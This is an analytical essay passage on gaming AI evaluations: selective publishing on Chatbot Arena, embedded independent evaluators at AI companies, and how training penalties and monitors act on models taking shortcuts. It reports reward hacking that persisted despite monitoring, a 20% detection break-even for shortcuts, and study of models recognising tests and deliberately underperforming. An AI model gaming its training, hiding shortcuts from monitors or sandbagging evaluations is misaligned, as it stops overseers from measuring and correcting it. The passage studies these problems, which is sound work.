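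A developer who can't find the fault should stop early, because 100 answers is the best of the table's four options in both cases with the fault. Stopping early is similar to giving a manipulable rating less weight than the data seem to justify. A test on a small sample would probably not have revealed this need, since a set of 100 answers has only about a 10% chance of containing the fault.

### When developers choose which results to publish

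Published scores influence which models people buy, so developers have a reason to selectively publish favourable ones. Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard now run by the company LMArena, rates models using votes. Users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and then decide which to release. They identified 27 versions that Meta tested privately before releasing Llama 4. They estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights received 29.7% between them.

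Private testing can inflate a published score even if the versions tested are identical. Suppose each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. If a developer tests 27 identical versions and publishes only the highest rating, that rating will be about 20 points above the true level on average, even though every rating is an honest measurement.

LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors and that any developer could submit more models. It said that it publishes a rating only for the version a developer releases. It also objected to simulations that treated all the versions as equally good, since a developer that tests several may find one that really is better.

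Both sides are partly right. Suppose the 27 versions also differ in true quality, meaning only how much voters like their answers, and the standard deviation is again 10. The winner will now score about 28 points above the average version, with about 14 of those points coming from higher quality and the rest from luck. If LMArena collects enough new votes after the release, only the points from luck will disappear, so a rival that could test only one version would still be at a disadvantage.

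Access to the data may matter as much as the number of tests. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of the site's data in a model's training data from zero to 70%, the rate at which its answers beat a reference model's rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This is the paper's widely quoted 112% gain. The test used questions similar to the leaderboard's, but an AI system judged the answers, so the figure doesn't show how far a model would climb in the public ranking. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which develops competing models. That is a reason to check the argument, but it doesn't refute it.

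In April 2025 Meta promoted Llama 4 Maverick with a high but misleading Arena rating. The rating belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version Meta released. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and it updated its own rules. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to go further by limiting how many private versions developers could test and forbidding them to withdraw scores.

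Customers can also consult outside firms that run many different tests themselves. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Artificial Analysis gave Google's model 53 points on its own index, the same score as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google doesn't calculate that score, which makes selective reporting harder. But the model was available only to selected users at the time, and an outside tester can't know how many unreleased versions came before the one it received.

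### Evaluators inside the companies

Two arrangements in late 2026 go beyond testing a finished model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

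| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Right to publish | Anthropic can't veto reports | Assessors publish independently |
| What the company can do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

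These terms address a weakness of ordinary benchmark results. An evaluator inside the company may be able to see the tests that went badly as well as the ones it announced, and a company without a veto can't simply suppress an unfavourable report.

The power to redact is less serious than a veto, but readers can't tell how much a missing passage would have changed their view. It would help if evaluators could always say whether a redaction affected their conclusions. Delays matter too, because a warning published after a model's release comes too late for anyone who was deciding whether to use it.

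The bank comparison makes the arrangement look better than it is, because a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away, whereas both AI companies agreed terms with evaluators voluntarily. Gujarat's reform took the choice of auditor away from the plants, but nobody has tested a similar reform on AI evaluators. The 2026 agreements are too recent to show whether evaluators will publish findings that harm the companies.

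An evaluator's freedom to choose tests also matters. An evaluator that can only confirm that a company ran its own test correctly may lend credibility to an easy test, as a perfect audit did for the product manager's test. OpenAI's assessors work within an agreed scope, so their value to the public will depend partly on how wide that scope is.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

A manager who considers falsifying a report can think about the penalty first. Training doesn't depend on an AI system making any such decision, because it makes behaviour that has already occurred more or less likely according to the score that behaviour received.

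Some of the arithmetic still applies. Suppose a shortcut gains 1 point if the monitor misses it and loses 4 if the monitor catches it. The shortcut breaks even at a 20% chance of detection, as lying did for the agent with £10,000 to gain and £40,000 to lose. Below 20%, training will tend to favour the shortcut over an honest attempt that scores zero, whether or not the model has any information that a monitor exists.

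Unlike an announced audit, which can deter a taxpayer who is never audited, a penalty in training acts only on shortcuts that the model takes and the monitor catches. The penalty also affects the whole attempt, including the written reasoning, and the developer can't be sure which part will change. In the Google run, the written reasoning changed but the model kept taking shortcuts.

Promises and threats in a model's instructions are a poor substitute for penalties in training. Su gave two language models 60 tasks, for 240 runs in total, and found that persuasive wording about incentives had no detectable effect on how often they succeeded. More computing resources raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%. The experiment measured success, not honesty, so a threat might still reduce false claims, but the result is a reason to doubt that a model will respond to a promised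 bonus as an employee would.

How well an economic result carries over to AI systems depends on what it assumes. Wang and Huang need only assume that a system behaves as if it were maximising a mixture of the score and the true goal, and they propose testing this by varying the resources available to the system. Frankel and Kartik's advice to under-weight a manipulable number also rests mainly on the fact that manipulation increases with the weight placed on that number.

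Alonso and Câmara's case for imperfect audits assumes that whoever designs the test foresees how far the executive will trust unaudited results. A model in training doesn't choose its own test and needn't have any view of what its developer believes, so their theorem doesn't justify monitoring a model less. The theorem is more relevant to the developer, which chooses its tests and can anticipate how customers and regulators will interpret the results.

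This boundary could shift as models become better at reasoning about their own evaluation. Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon examines whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms on them. A model that did so would be closer to the strategic agents of economic theory, because its behaviour in a test would depend on its prediction of how the developer would use the result. The theorems still wouldn't apply automatically, because most of them also assume that the principal knows the agent's preferences, and AI developers are often still trying to find those out.
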